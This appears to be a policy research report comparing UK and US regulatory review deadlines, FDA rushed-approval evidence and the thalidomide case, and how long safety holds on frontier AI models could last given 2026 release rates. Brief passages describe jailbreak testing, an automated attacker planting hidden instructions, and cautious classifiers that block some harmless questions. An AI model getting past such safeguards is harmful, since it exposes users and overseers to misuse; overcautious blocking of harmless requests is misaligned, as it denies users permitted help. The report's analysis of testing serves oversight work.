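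Ministers later ordered the buyer to sell its whole stake, and the buyer challenged the order, partly because the notice was late. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime* reports that the court accepted there had been a procedural flaw but did not think it enough to invalidate the order. The flaw was probably the misdirected email. If so, the order stood despite a day's delay, even though the Act provides that a call-in notice "may not be given" after six months. But ministers had made their decision and told FTDI within the time limit. A minister who had not decided by the last day would be in a weaker position.

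### How to assess a missed deadline

Someone facing a late decision can work through these questions:

1. Does the statute already provide the answer? If it includes deemed approval or a bar on acting late, the court applies that rule and the other questions don't arise.
2. What is the deadline for? A limit meant to keep cases moving rarely ends the power to decide. A limit meant to tell people when they are free to act is more likely to.
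3. Who has the delay harmed? One day usually does little damage. A year may be unfair, and so may a single day if someone has already relied on the deadline.
4. Does the applicant have another remedy? If there is an appeal, or a court can compel a decision, Parliament had less need to cancel late ones.
5. Would cancelling the decision defeat the scheme? Judges are reluctant to let an official's mistake remove protection from the public.

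The answers can conflict, and the courts have not ranked them.

### A national security order made one day late

Suppose ministers review a foreign fund's purchase of a drone company and make a final order blocking the deal the day after the second statutory review period ends. The clock has not stopped at any point, and the fund has refused a voluntary extension.

The fund would first argue that the time limit is part of the power, because ministers "may, during the assessment period, make a final order". On this reading, they can't make one after the period ends. The fund would add that ministers have already used their own extension and need the buyer's agreement for any more time. If a late order were valid, ministers could take an extra day without that agreement, and it isn't obvious why they couldn't take ten. The fund could also point to the presumption in favour of certainty about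 property.

Ministers would reply that Parliament passed the Act to protect national security, and that one day's delay did the fund no harm. The limit in *Soneji* was explicit too, and the orders there also took people's property. Parliament could have said that a late order has no effect, but did not. Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, the High Court must also normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. The fund would argue that this rule can't create a power ministers never had.

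The consequences of cancelling the order also support the ministers' case. Ministers can't normally call in the same deal twice, so if the purchase needed approval, they might have no choice but to clear it. Missing the deadline by one day could then force them to approve a deal they had found dangerous.

The fund has the better argument on the wording, but a court would probably look for a way to uphold the order. That would be harder if the purchase hadn't needed approval and the fund had completed it on Wednesday morning, before the order arrived. No court appears to have decided the point. In *Guraj*, the Supreme Court noted that the Court of Appeal had given conflicting rulings on whether judges could make confiscation orders after the outer time limit, but did not resolve the conflict.

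The fund should not ignore the order, because breaching it is an offence with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It normally has 28 days to challenge the order.

### A merger sent to phase 2 one day late

For a merger, the answer depends on which deadline the CMA has missed. If phase 1 ends on a Friday with no decision, the Enterprise Act bars the CMA from referring a planned merger to phase 2 on the Monday, so the court does not consider prejudice. The CMA could argue only that the deadline had not passed, for example because a company's late answer had extended phase 1. It has no equivalent here to the separate power that allowed it to proceed in the Apple case.

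Now suppose the CMA decides on time that the merger could harm competition, and the companies offer to sell a business to avoid phase 2. The CMA rejects the offer and refers the merger on working day 51, one day after its deadline. The Act doesn't expressly bar this reference.

The companies would argue that they need certainty, and that their finance or contracts may depend on the date. The CMA would answer that Parliament barred late references in another situation but not in this one. It would also argue that its duty to refer continued, and that cancelling the reference would let through a merger it already had reason to think harmful. The CMA would probably win if it was a day late. If it was three months late and the companies had lost their funding, the unfairness test in *Guraj* would give them a much stronger case, though that test comes from criminal law and a court might adapt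 it.

### Going to court during the delay

Once the deadline has passed, an applicant can ask for a mandatory order (formerly called mandamus). This requires the regulator to decide, usually by a set date, but doesn't normally dictate the answer, so the applicant may win the case and then be refused. An applicant can also ask for a declaration, a formal ruling on the legal position. This would be more useful if the hold may have ended automatically, because the company needs to know whether it can lawfully close a deal or release a product. Compensation is harder to get. In 2025 the Court of Appeal rejected a human rights claim over the lack of compensation under the national security rules, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal clarifies compensation rights*.

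The court process is slow compared with a short hold. An applicant usually can't complain of a missed deadline until it has passed. Under the ordinary procedure, the applicant then writes to the regulator and allows about 14 days for a reply. If the applicant brings a claim, the regulator has 21 days to respond before a judge normally considers the papers. After a six-week hold, these steps take the applicant to the end of week 11 without an order. Judges can move faster in urgent cases, and a regulator may decide quickly once it receives the letter.

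Full challenges take much longer. The buyer in the *FTDI* case filed its claim on 3 December 2024 and received judgment 234 days later, on 25 July 2025, even though the court had expedited the hearing. In the Apple case, the tribunal ruled about four months after the CMA started its investigation, and the appeal took another eight months.

An applicant can ask a judge to suspend the restriction while the case continues. The buyer in *FTDI* tried this, and the court refused. Brick Court Chambers' *Divisional Court considers interim relief for first time* (2025) describes the decision as the first such ruling under the Act. The court heard the request 44 days after the claim, two days longer than a six-week hold. An AI developer who wanted to publish a model's weights during a safety review would probably find it even harder to persuade a judge, because nobody could undo the release if the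 regulator later won.

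## Do deadlines and automatic approval lead to worse decisions?

Regulators with a deadline make many of their decisions just before it. Medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved just before a deadline have probably caused more safety problems than others, although economists at the agency dispute this. There is much less evidence on automatic approval. The best-known case is a drug that was never automatically approved, because the reviewer kept restarting the clock.

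### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

From 1938 to 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to file an application with evidence that the drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling. The FDA could extend that period by written notice, up to a maximum of 180 days after the filing.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors often prescribed for morning sickness. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, the drug was already available in some two dozen countries. Supervisors gave the application to their newest recruit, Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the FDA a month earlier, because they thought it would be "a very easy one", as Kelsey recalls in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

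Kelsey found that the animal and human studies were incomplete and that Merrell had not looked at long-term safety, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. Smithsonian Magazine adds that much of the clinical evidence consisted of doctors' testimonials. Kelsey told Merrell that the application was incomplete rather than rejecting it, and this started a new 60-day clock. The historian John Swann says in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that this happened several times because Kelsey kept asking for evidence.

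Kelsey did not know at first that thalidomide could injure a foetus. The earliest warning, in a British medical journal in December 1960, was about nerve damage. German doctors first publicly connected the drug with birth defects in November 1961, 14 months after Merrell applied. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

If Kelsey had let the 60 days pass, Merrell could have started selling thalidomide in November 1960, before even the reports of nerve damage. The longest postponement would have run out in March 1961. Kelsey kept the drug off the market because she could call the application incomplete as often as the evidence warranted. The FCA can do the same with incomplete notices, and financial firms have reason to complain about it, because under such a rule it is hard to distinguish a reviewer with good reasons from one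 who is behind with the work. A strict cap on restarts would prevent abuse, but in 1960 it would have allowed thalidomide onto the market.

The protection also depended on somebody acting every 60 days. Thalidomide was only Kelsey's second application, so she had no backlog to distract her. Smithsonian Magazine reports that she remembered at least one other drug going on sale automatically because the 60th day had passed. We can't tell from the thalidomide case alone how often automatic approval released harmful drugs, or how many useful drugs reached patients sooner because of it.

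The hold also did not cover the tablets Merrell had already sent to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, and some of those doctors' patients had babies with the same injuries.

On 10 October 1962 President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe (University of Chicago Magazine, *Keeping watch*). The amendments also ended automatic approval. The FDA now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and if it missed that limit the drug stayed off the market.

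### Deadlines without automatic approval

The new limit had little force. Between 1980 and 1992, the median review took 26.6 months, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Patients' groups and drug companies complained, and Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would aim to review nine in ten applications within 12 months, or six months for "priority" drugs that were much better than existing treatments. The 12-month target became ten months in 1997.

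If the FDA misses one of these deadlines, the drug is not deemed approved and the company has to keep waiting. No law requires the FDA to meet them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The pressure to meet them is financial. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) explains that the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. The American experience since 1992 is therefore evidence only about deadlines, not automatic approval.

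### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drug approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline. They found that 14% of the drugs approved in those months later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. They counted a problem as serious if the drug was withdrawn from the market or given a new black-box warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label.

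The FDA replied that the study contained mistakes. Carpenter agreed, corrected them and added newer data. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that, in the revised figures, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had a severe problem, against 5% of 226 others. The gap hardly changed, but the ratio fell from almost five to three. Those percentages are only about 13 drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to about six, so a dispute over a few approval dates matters a good deal.

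Carpenter and a different team then examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the monthly chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, that chance was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak came in the 12th month when the deadline was 12 months, and approvals in the tenth month rose sharply after the deadline moved to ten months. It is hard to think of a cause for this pattern other than the deadlines.

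The safety finding is harder to interpret, because the FDA did not assign drugs to early or late approval at random. Reviewers may take longest over drugs that worry them, and those drugs might cause more safety problems however long the review lasted. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience, but they could not adjust for reviewers' private doubts. Their comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, some of which were presumably late because of such doubts, which weakens the objection but does not eliminate it.

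In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported clear errors in the analysis's data and obvious factors that it left out. After correcting for both, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli is the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so the critics knew the agency's records well but also had a stake in the result.

Two later studies used other data. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed medicines approved from 2001 to 2010 until February 2017.

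| Study | Medicines | Problems counted | Near-deadline approvals compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | Black-box warnings and withdrawals | Odds of a new warning 3.27 times as high; odds of withdrawal 6.92 times as high |
| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219 | Black-box warnings and withdrawals | No association with the timing of the review |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 | The same, plus FDA safety communications | 1.90 times the rate of problems |

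The study from the FDA database included 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new black-box warnings, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Downing and colleagues counted 123 safety events, and the plausible range for their estimate is 1.19 to 3.05. A doubling is a better guess than the sevenfold figure for withdrawals, because withdrawals are so rare that a few cases can change the estimate a lot.

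Downing and colleagues also found that medicines reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later problems. Quick reviews are not necessarily careless, and straightforward drugs probably get through faster. However, *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals* cites studies that link shorter reviews to more safety actions.

It is also unclear whether the 1992 deadlines made American medicines more dangerous overall. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the Act. Nardinelli also co-authored this paper. The result could be because the deadlines mostly changed the month in which the FDA approved its harder cases, or because they caused some harm that better-staffed reviews offset.

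### The December rush

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) uses approval dates to test for rushing, a method that depends less on how difficult a drug is to review. Regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea gave 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia. No law made drugs due on those dates, and Cohen, Gurun and Li think regulators were trying to finish pending work before holidays and the end of the month or year.

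Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. Companies don't appear to have caused this by timing risky applications to arrive in a busy month, because American drugs whose filing dates made them due in December had no more adverse effects than others. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel, and the excess in adverse effects was larger in years when December was especially crowded.

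Adverse-effect reports are a rough measure, because a popular drug attracts more of them and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. The American result is also only weakly significant with the fullest set of controls, though the European one is stronger. The estimate that rushed approvals caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year assumes that haste was responsible for all of the excess, so it is best read as an indication of the possible harm.

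Regulators in this study hurried even though they faced no penalty for being late, which suggests that removing a statutory deadline would not remove the rush. The authors propose re-examining drugs approved in busy periods before they go on sale, and capping a month's approvals at twice the recent monthly average.

### What agencies give up to be on time

Studies of drug reviews suggest that outside advice is one of the first things a regulator drops when it is short of time. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to consult an advisory committee on drugs subject to the deadlines than on earlier ones. In a 2003 survey by the US health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to discuss applications and had to rush to finish labels at the end. Labels tell doctors about doses and dangerous combinations, so a rushed label can do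 harm even if the drug was rightly approved.

In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Gersen and O'Connell study the same problem across American government. They treat a deadline as a way for politicians to control an agency, much like a budget cut or a new appointment. They examine how long agencies under deadlines take to act, and whether they turn to alternative procedures and involve the public less. A missed deadline is easier for outsiders to notice than a dropped consultation. Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that the FDA is punished quickly and predictably for lateness, while the damage from a poor decision may take years to appear.

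Many agencies miss their deadlines. Mastrodimos (2023) calls delay a chronic problem and reports that US federal agencies had failed to meet more than 1,400 statutory deadlines.

### The case for deadlines

Delay also harms people, because patients with fatal illnesses can die before a careful review finishes. Critics of the FDA in the 1970s and 1980s complained mainly that it was slow to approve drugs it was going to approve anyway. The FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 Act to 12.9 months in the two decades after it, and to 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022.

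Reviews also became much more predictable, so companies could plan factories and loans around them. The middle half of review times spanned 23.6 months before 1992 and 4.1 months in the last period.

The improvement can't be credited to the deadlines alone, because the fees arrived with them. Staff at the FDA's drug review centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Without the money, the same people would have had to work faster, and the FDA may now be in that position. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported in November that the agency was still recovering from the mass departure of staff in 2025.

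The FDA has tried much shorter reviews. A pilot launched by its former commissioner, Marty Makary, offered vouchers for a decision in one to two months to companies whose products served national priorities. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called that timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*). The FDA awarded 22 vouchers but has given out none since Makary left in May. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the health department says the pilot is continuing.

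Some people who campaigned for faster drug approval came to regret it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who said that campaigners and regulators had together released toxic drugs without rigorous evidence that they worked. However, Cohen and colleagues point out that a hurried approval may do more good than harm if regulators are generally too cautious. Their data can't settle the question because they cover adverse effects but not the patients whom the drugs helped.

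### What automatic approval adds

Deemed approval can let a drug or a deal go ahead without anyone having read the application, whereas the FDA has at least read it even when hurrying to meet a target. The drug-deadline studies don't measure that risk, because an application the FDA hasn't decided on time remains unapproved.

They also leave out rejected drugs, so they can't show whether deadlines lead to hasty refusals. Carpenter and colleagues note that rejecting a drug just before the deadline often returns the work to the company, and risks the FDA's reputation less than a bad approval would. Reviewers would be far more tempted to do this if missing the deadline meant automatic approval. A reviewer who had read only half the file by the last day could object, or find the application incomplete, and nobody could blame them for letting something dangerous through.

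Where a regulator has enough staff, approvals that nobody has examined are probably a small part of the harm from deemed approval. Unnecessary refusals and restarts may be a larger part, but official figures rarely include them. The FCA's record on changes in control fits this, since the FCA is almost never late but has drawn complaints about incomplete notices. Where staff are short, deemed approval doesn't guarantee speed, as the MHRA's queue of clinical trials showed.

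### From drugs to other reviews

Decisions almost certainly bunch near deadlines outside medicine too. British ministers' national security call-ins also cluster at the end of the first review. But ministers can move a doubtful deal into a longer assessment, while an FDA reviewer with doubts about a drug has to approve it, send the application back or miss the target. A second stage for difficult cases removes much of the reason to rush an approval.

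The findings on harm from rushed drug approvals are harder to apply to other regulators, partly because drugs are unusually easy to study. A bad approval can be traced through warnings, withdrawals and reports from doctors. Nobody keeps a comparable record of mergers that the CMA should have blocked, so rushed merger decisions could do damage without it appearing in any data.

Drug companies also gather most of their evidence before the clock starts. Human trials typically last five to ten years, and reviewers mainly check the results. Testers of a frontier AI model would have to produce much of the evidence themselves during the hold, so a short deadline would leave them with less evidence and less time to think about it. A rushed review is therefore probably riskier for a model than for a drug, unless the developer has to file thorough test results at the start.

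## How often are frontier models released, and how long does testing take?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a new flagship model about every ten weeks. Automated safety tests can finish within hours, but tests that depend on people, or on tasks that take the model days to complete, take much longer. The restrictions that the US government and the developers placed on new models between April and July 2026 lasted from 13 days to about two months.

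### Release dates

For this count, a flagship is a model from the most capable line that a developer sells to the general public. The table gives each model's launch date, counting public previews and launches to selected customers shortly before everyone else. Google (2026) lists its dates in a changelog for software developers, and most of the Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

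| Developer | Model | Launch | Days since its previous flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 64 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
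| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 48 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 |
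| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 236 |

The median release interval is 69 days at OpenAI, based on only three intervals, and 70 at Anthropic. Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026*, a blog post, dates GPT-5.5 to 23 April. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) cover the two most recent launches. OpenAI also updated its models quickly in 2025, launching GPT-5 on 7 August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, according to 9to5Mac.

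Anthropic's median depends slightly on which models count as flagships. When it launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic called it the best model in the world for coding, although Sonnet is a cheaper line than Opus. Counting Sonnet 4.5 would cut the median to about 63 days. The 153 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 cover two intervals, because Fable 5.1 came in between.

Google's median interval between flagship releases is about 165 days, but this is a poor guide to the next release because two of the four intervals lasted nearly eight months and one lasted seven weeks. Google had planned to release another flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in the summer of 2026. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported that it missed its June launch, and the changelog still had no entry for it when Gemini 4 Argon came out in October. Later that month Google released Gemini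 4 Carbon, which Anthropic used to represent Google when it compared Fable 5.2 with rival models. If Carbon counts as a flagship, Google's median falls to 93 days.

The three companies together launched ten flagships between 16 April and 17 November 2026, with a median gap of 17 days between launches. Including Carbon would shorten the median to about two weeks. The gaps varied widely, with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra launching two days apart after more than nine weeks without a flagship from any of the three companies.

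### Models that a flagship count leaves out

Anthropic launched five models between 1 September and 9 November 2026, and only two of them were flagships. One of the others, Claude Opus 5.5, came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said it performed at Fable 5.1's level on most work. A regulator that reviewed only flagships would have missed a model that was nearly as capable and cheaper to run.

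Previews cause a similar problem. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model 84 days before it released the stable version. It never listed a stable version of Gemini 3 Pro. Developers used the preview for 111 days before Google shut it down and sent their requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a preview. A law that applied only to stable versions would never have covered Gemini 3 Pro.

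### What outside testers have had time to do

AISI, the UK's testing body, had access to Fable 5 before its launch on 9 June. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak "within a brief initial testing window", but did not say how long that window was. A universal jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards that works across many different requests. AISI therefore had not finished its work on the most serious kind of weakness when the model went on sale.

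Other testers had found no universal jailbreak by then. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, had produced none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But three days after the launch, the US government acted against Fable 5, apparently because of a jailbreak that Amazon had reported. It is unclear whether that jailbreak was universal, but the episode shows why it is hard to know when this kind of testing is complete. A tester who breaks the safeguards can report it the same day, but failing to break them doesn't show that more testing would also fail.

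AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic (2026), it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes mandatory review, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI models to test before deployment since 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well (described in *LLMs on Lockdown*, Jordamøn 2026), and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

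If CAISI had done its 40 evaluations one at a time over at most 28 months, each would have taken three weeks or less on average. It probably ran some at the same time, so individual evaluations could have taken longer. The James Madison Institute cites a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share models with significant new abilities "a few weeks" before release. The proposal would need no new law.

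### Tests that finish in hours

Many safety tests need no human participants. The model receives a fixed set of tasks, and software or another AI model grades the answers. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model of October 2026, one test consisted of 600 requests about elections, half of them harmful. In another, an automated attacker tried 200 times to plant hidden instructions in each of 54 coding and computer scenarios, 10,800 attempts in total. A developer can run thousands of these tasks at once, so the time needed depends mostly on the available computing power.

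OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 shows how large that effect can be. OpenAI reports in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The calculation below assumes that the work divides perfectly between chips, which real jobs never quite do.

| A100-equivalent chips | Time for 700,000 GPU hours |
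|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 29 days |
| 100 | About 292 days |

A regulator that repeated the search with a hundred chips would therefore still be working on it after several more flagship models had come out. It could ask the developer for the results, or for computing time, but either would make it more dependent on the company it was reviewing.

More chips do not shorten a test when a single attempt takes a long time. ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, has time limits of two and six hours. One protein design test that Anthropic reports gives the model 24 hours. Anthropic has also described a genomics project on which Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, worked largely by itself for more than a week. A test built around a similar project would take more than a week however much hardware the testers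 had, and longer if they had to fix a mistake and start again. As models work alone for longer, the slowest automated tests will take longer to run.

### Tests that take weeks

For models at the frontier, Anthropic also runs chemical and biological weapons tests with human experts and participants. It skipped these for Haiku 5.5 and used only automated tests, because that model is not at the frontier. Unlike automated tests, human trials can show how much better people do on a dangerous task when the model helps them.

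Suppose testers recruit 40 people without biology training, then let half use the model and give the other half only a search engine. If recruitment and background checks take two weeks, the sessions one week and expert marking another, the trial lasts four weeks. Testers could do most of the recruitment and checks before the developer hands over the model, but the sessions and marking would have to wait because they need the model or the participants' answers.

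Testers can sometimes do laboratory work in advance too. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. It compared the model's predictions with unpublished measurements of candidates that Dyno Therapeutics had developed. Growing and measuring new viruses for every model would have been far slower. But unpublished results are in limited supply, and they lose their value as a test once a model has seen them in training.

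Developers also save time by comparing a new model with one they have already tested. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 did not reach its higher risk thresholds for biological weapons or autonomy. It applied the same conclusion to Sonnet 5.5 after finding it less capable on most tests, and Sonnet 5.5 went on sale six days after Opus 5.5. This shortcut is sensible for smaller models, but it can miss a skill at which the smaller model is better. Haiku 5.5 outperformed Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it is much less capable overall. Developers usually cannot use the shortcut for a new flagship, because they have no stronger model to compare it with.

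Safeguards add work near the end of testing. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" finding and fixing weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards, and its human testers continued after the first customers had access. Each fix changes the system, so testers have to recheck at least some of it.

### Four restrictions in the United States

In 2026 the US government and the developers restricted new models in several ways. Only one of the four arrangements in the table has a fixed time limit.

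| Restriction | Trigger | Legal basis | Length | Deadline | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early government access to new models | A developer asks for an assessment | Executive order; voluntary | Up to 30 days before release | 30 days | Continuing |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Apparently a jailbreak reported by Amazon | Export controls | 19 days | None known | Anthropic restored access on 1 July |
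| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | A government request | None cited | 13 days | None | General release on 9 July |
| Restriction of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's concern about hacking | None; Anthropic's decision | Six to ten weeks | None | Release of a similar model with stronger safeguards |

### The 30-day framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and then a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review (Reddy, *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The government can have access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

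The 30 days limit how early the government gets the model, but do not prevent the developer from releasing it. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The White House had considered something much stronger in May, when economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the planned process to FDA drug approval. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order ruled out an FDA for AI but began building what one would need, including a benchmark for measuring when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. British MPs had found that the UK lacked definitions of this kind.

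The president could not have made the process compulsory by order alone. Just Security points out that the order relies on no statute that would allow this, and expects that courts would quickly block a permit system without one. Formally, a developer could therefore release its model if its 30 days ran out without an answer or if it never took part.

People disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary "in name only", and reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the 30 days can be extended, or what the government does if it finds something alarming late in that period.

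### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic suspended access to it and to Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards removed for approved security organisations. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls, which Brennan Center (2026) describes as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic probably withdrew the models from everyone because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

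The legal basis was weak. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. But a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the bureau that runs export controls has said that potential access to such material is not a release of it, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The government could in principle have put the model itself on the list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that was due to create the entry covering it.

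Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. The decision also interrupted a model that customers were already using, rather than delaying a release. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days later. The government had set itself no public deadline, so in the meantime customers could not know whether to wait or move to a competitor.

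### GPT-5.6 and Washington's request

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before launch. At the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the request as pressure and says that the government vetted the partners. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the tools from users, businesses and network defenders.

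OpenAI cited no law that required it to wait and gave no end date beyond "the coming weeks". Anthropic's models were still off the market when the preview began, which must have made refusing look riskier. LLM Reference's *GPT-5.6 Models by OpenAI* and the software company Box both date general availability to 9 July, so the restriction lasted 13 days. Counting GPT-5.6 from 9 July instead of 26 June would change the intervals before and after it from 64 and 69 days to 77 and 56, and raise OpenAI's median to 75 days.

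### Restrictions that developers chose

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but judged the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to selected security and infrastructure organisations instead, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It set no date for a wider release, but would offer models of this strength to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

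Anthropic considered that condition met on 9 June, when it launched Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. The wait had lasted six to ten weeks, depending on which day in April it is counted from. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner, accepting that they would sometimes block harmless questions. Part of the original limit remained, because the version without the cyber safeguards was still restricted to approved organisations.

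OpenAI similarly delayed GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, after concluding that the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. At that level, a model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step help. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers within days. It kept the strongest hacking features for a small group of trusted testers.

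By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5.6 was safer than Astra because it did not reach the critical level. Yet GPT-5.6 customers waited 13 days after launch because the government asked, while OpenAI expected Astra customers to wait only days. The comparison is imperfect because much of Astra's delay came before launch, and OpenAI did not say how long it was.

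## How long could a hold on a frontier model justifiably last?

Under plausible but uncertain assumptions about testing and harm, a regulator could justify holding back a flagship model for one to three weeks if it runs on the developer's own servers, and for about five weeks if the developer plans to let anyone download it. Nobody has measured how much harm a hold would prevent, so these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Most review periods in UK law are longer, and several are longer than the time between flagship releases.

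### UK review periods against the release interval

Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a flagship about every 70 days in 2026. The table compares the main UK periods with that interval. The last column uses 153 days, the time from Anthropic's Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, which covers two launch intervals. Google's median interval is close to this, at about 165 days, so the column also gives an idea of how the periods would affect a slower developer.

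| UK review period | Calendar days | Share of 70 days | Share of 153 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger report by a large digital firm | 14 | 20% | 9% |
| Clinical trial, first review | 30 | 43% | 20% |
| National security, first review | 42 | 60% | 27% |
| Merger, phase 1 | 56 | 80% | 37% |
| FCA, change in control | 84 | 120% | 55% |
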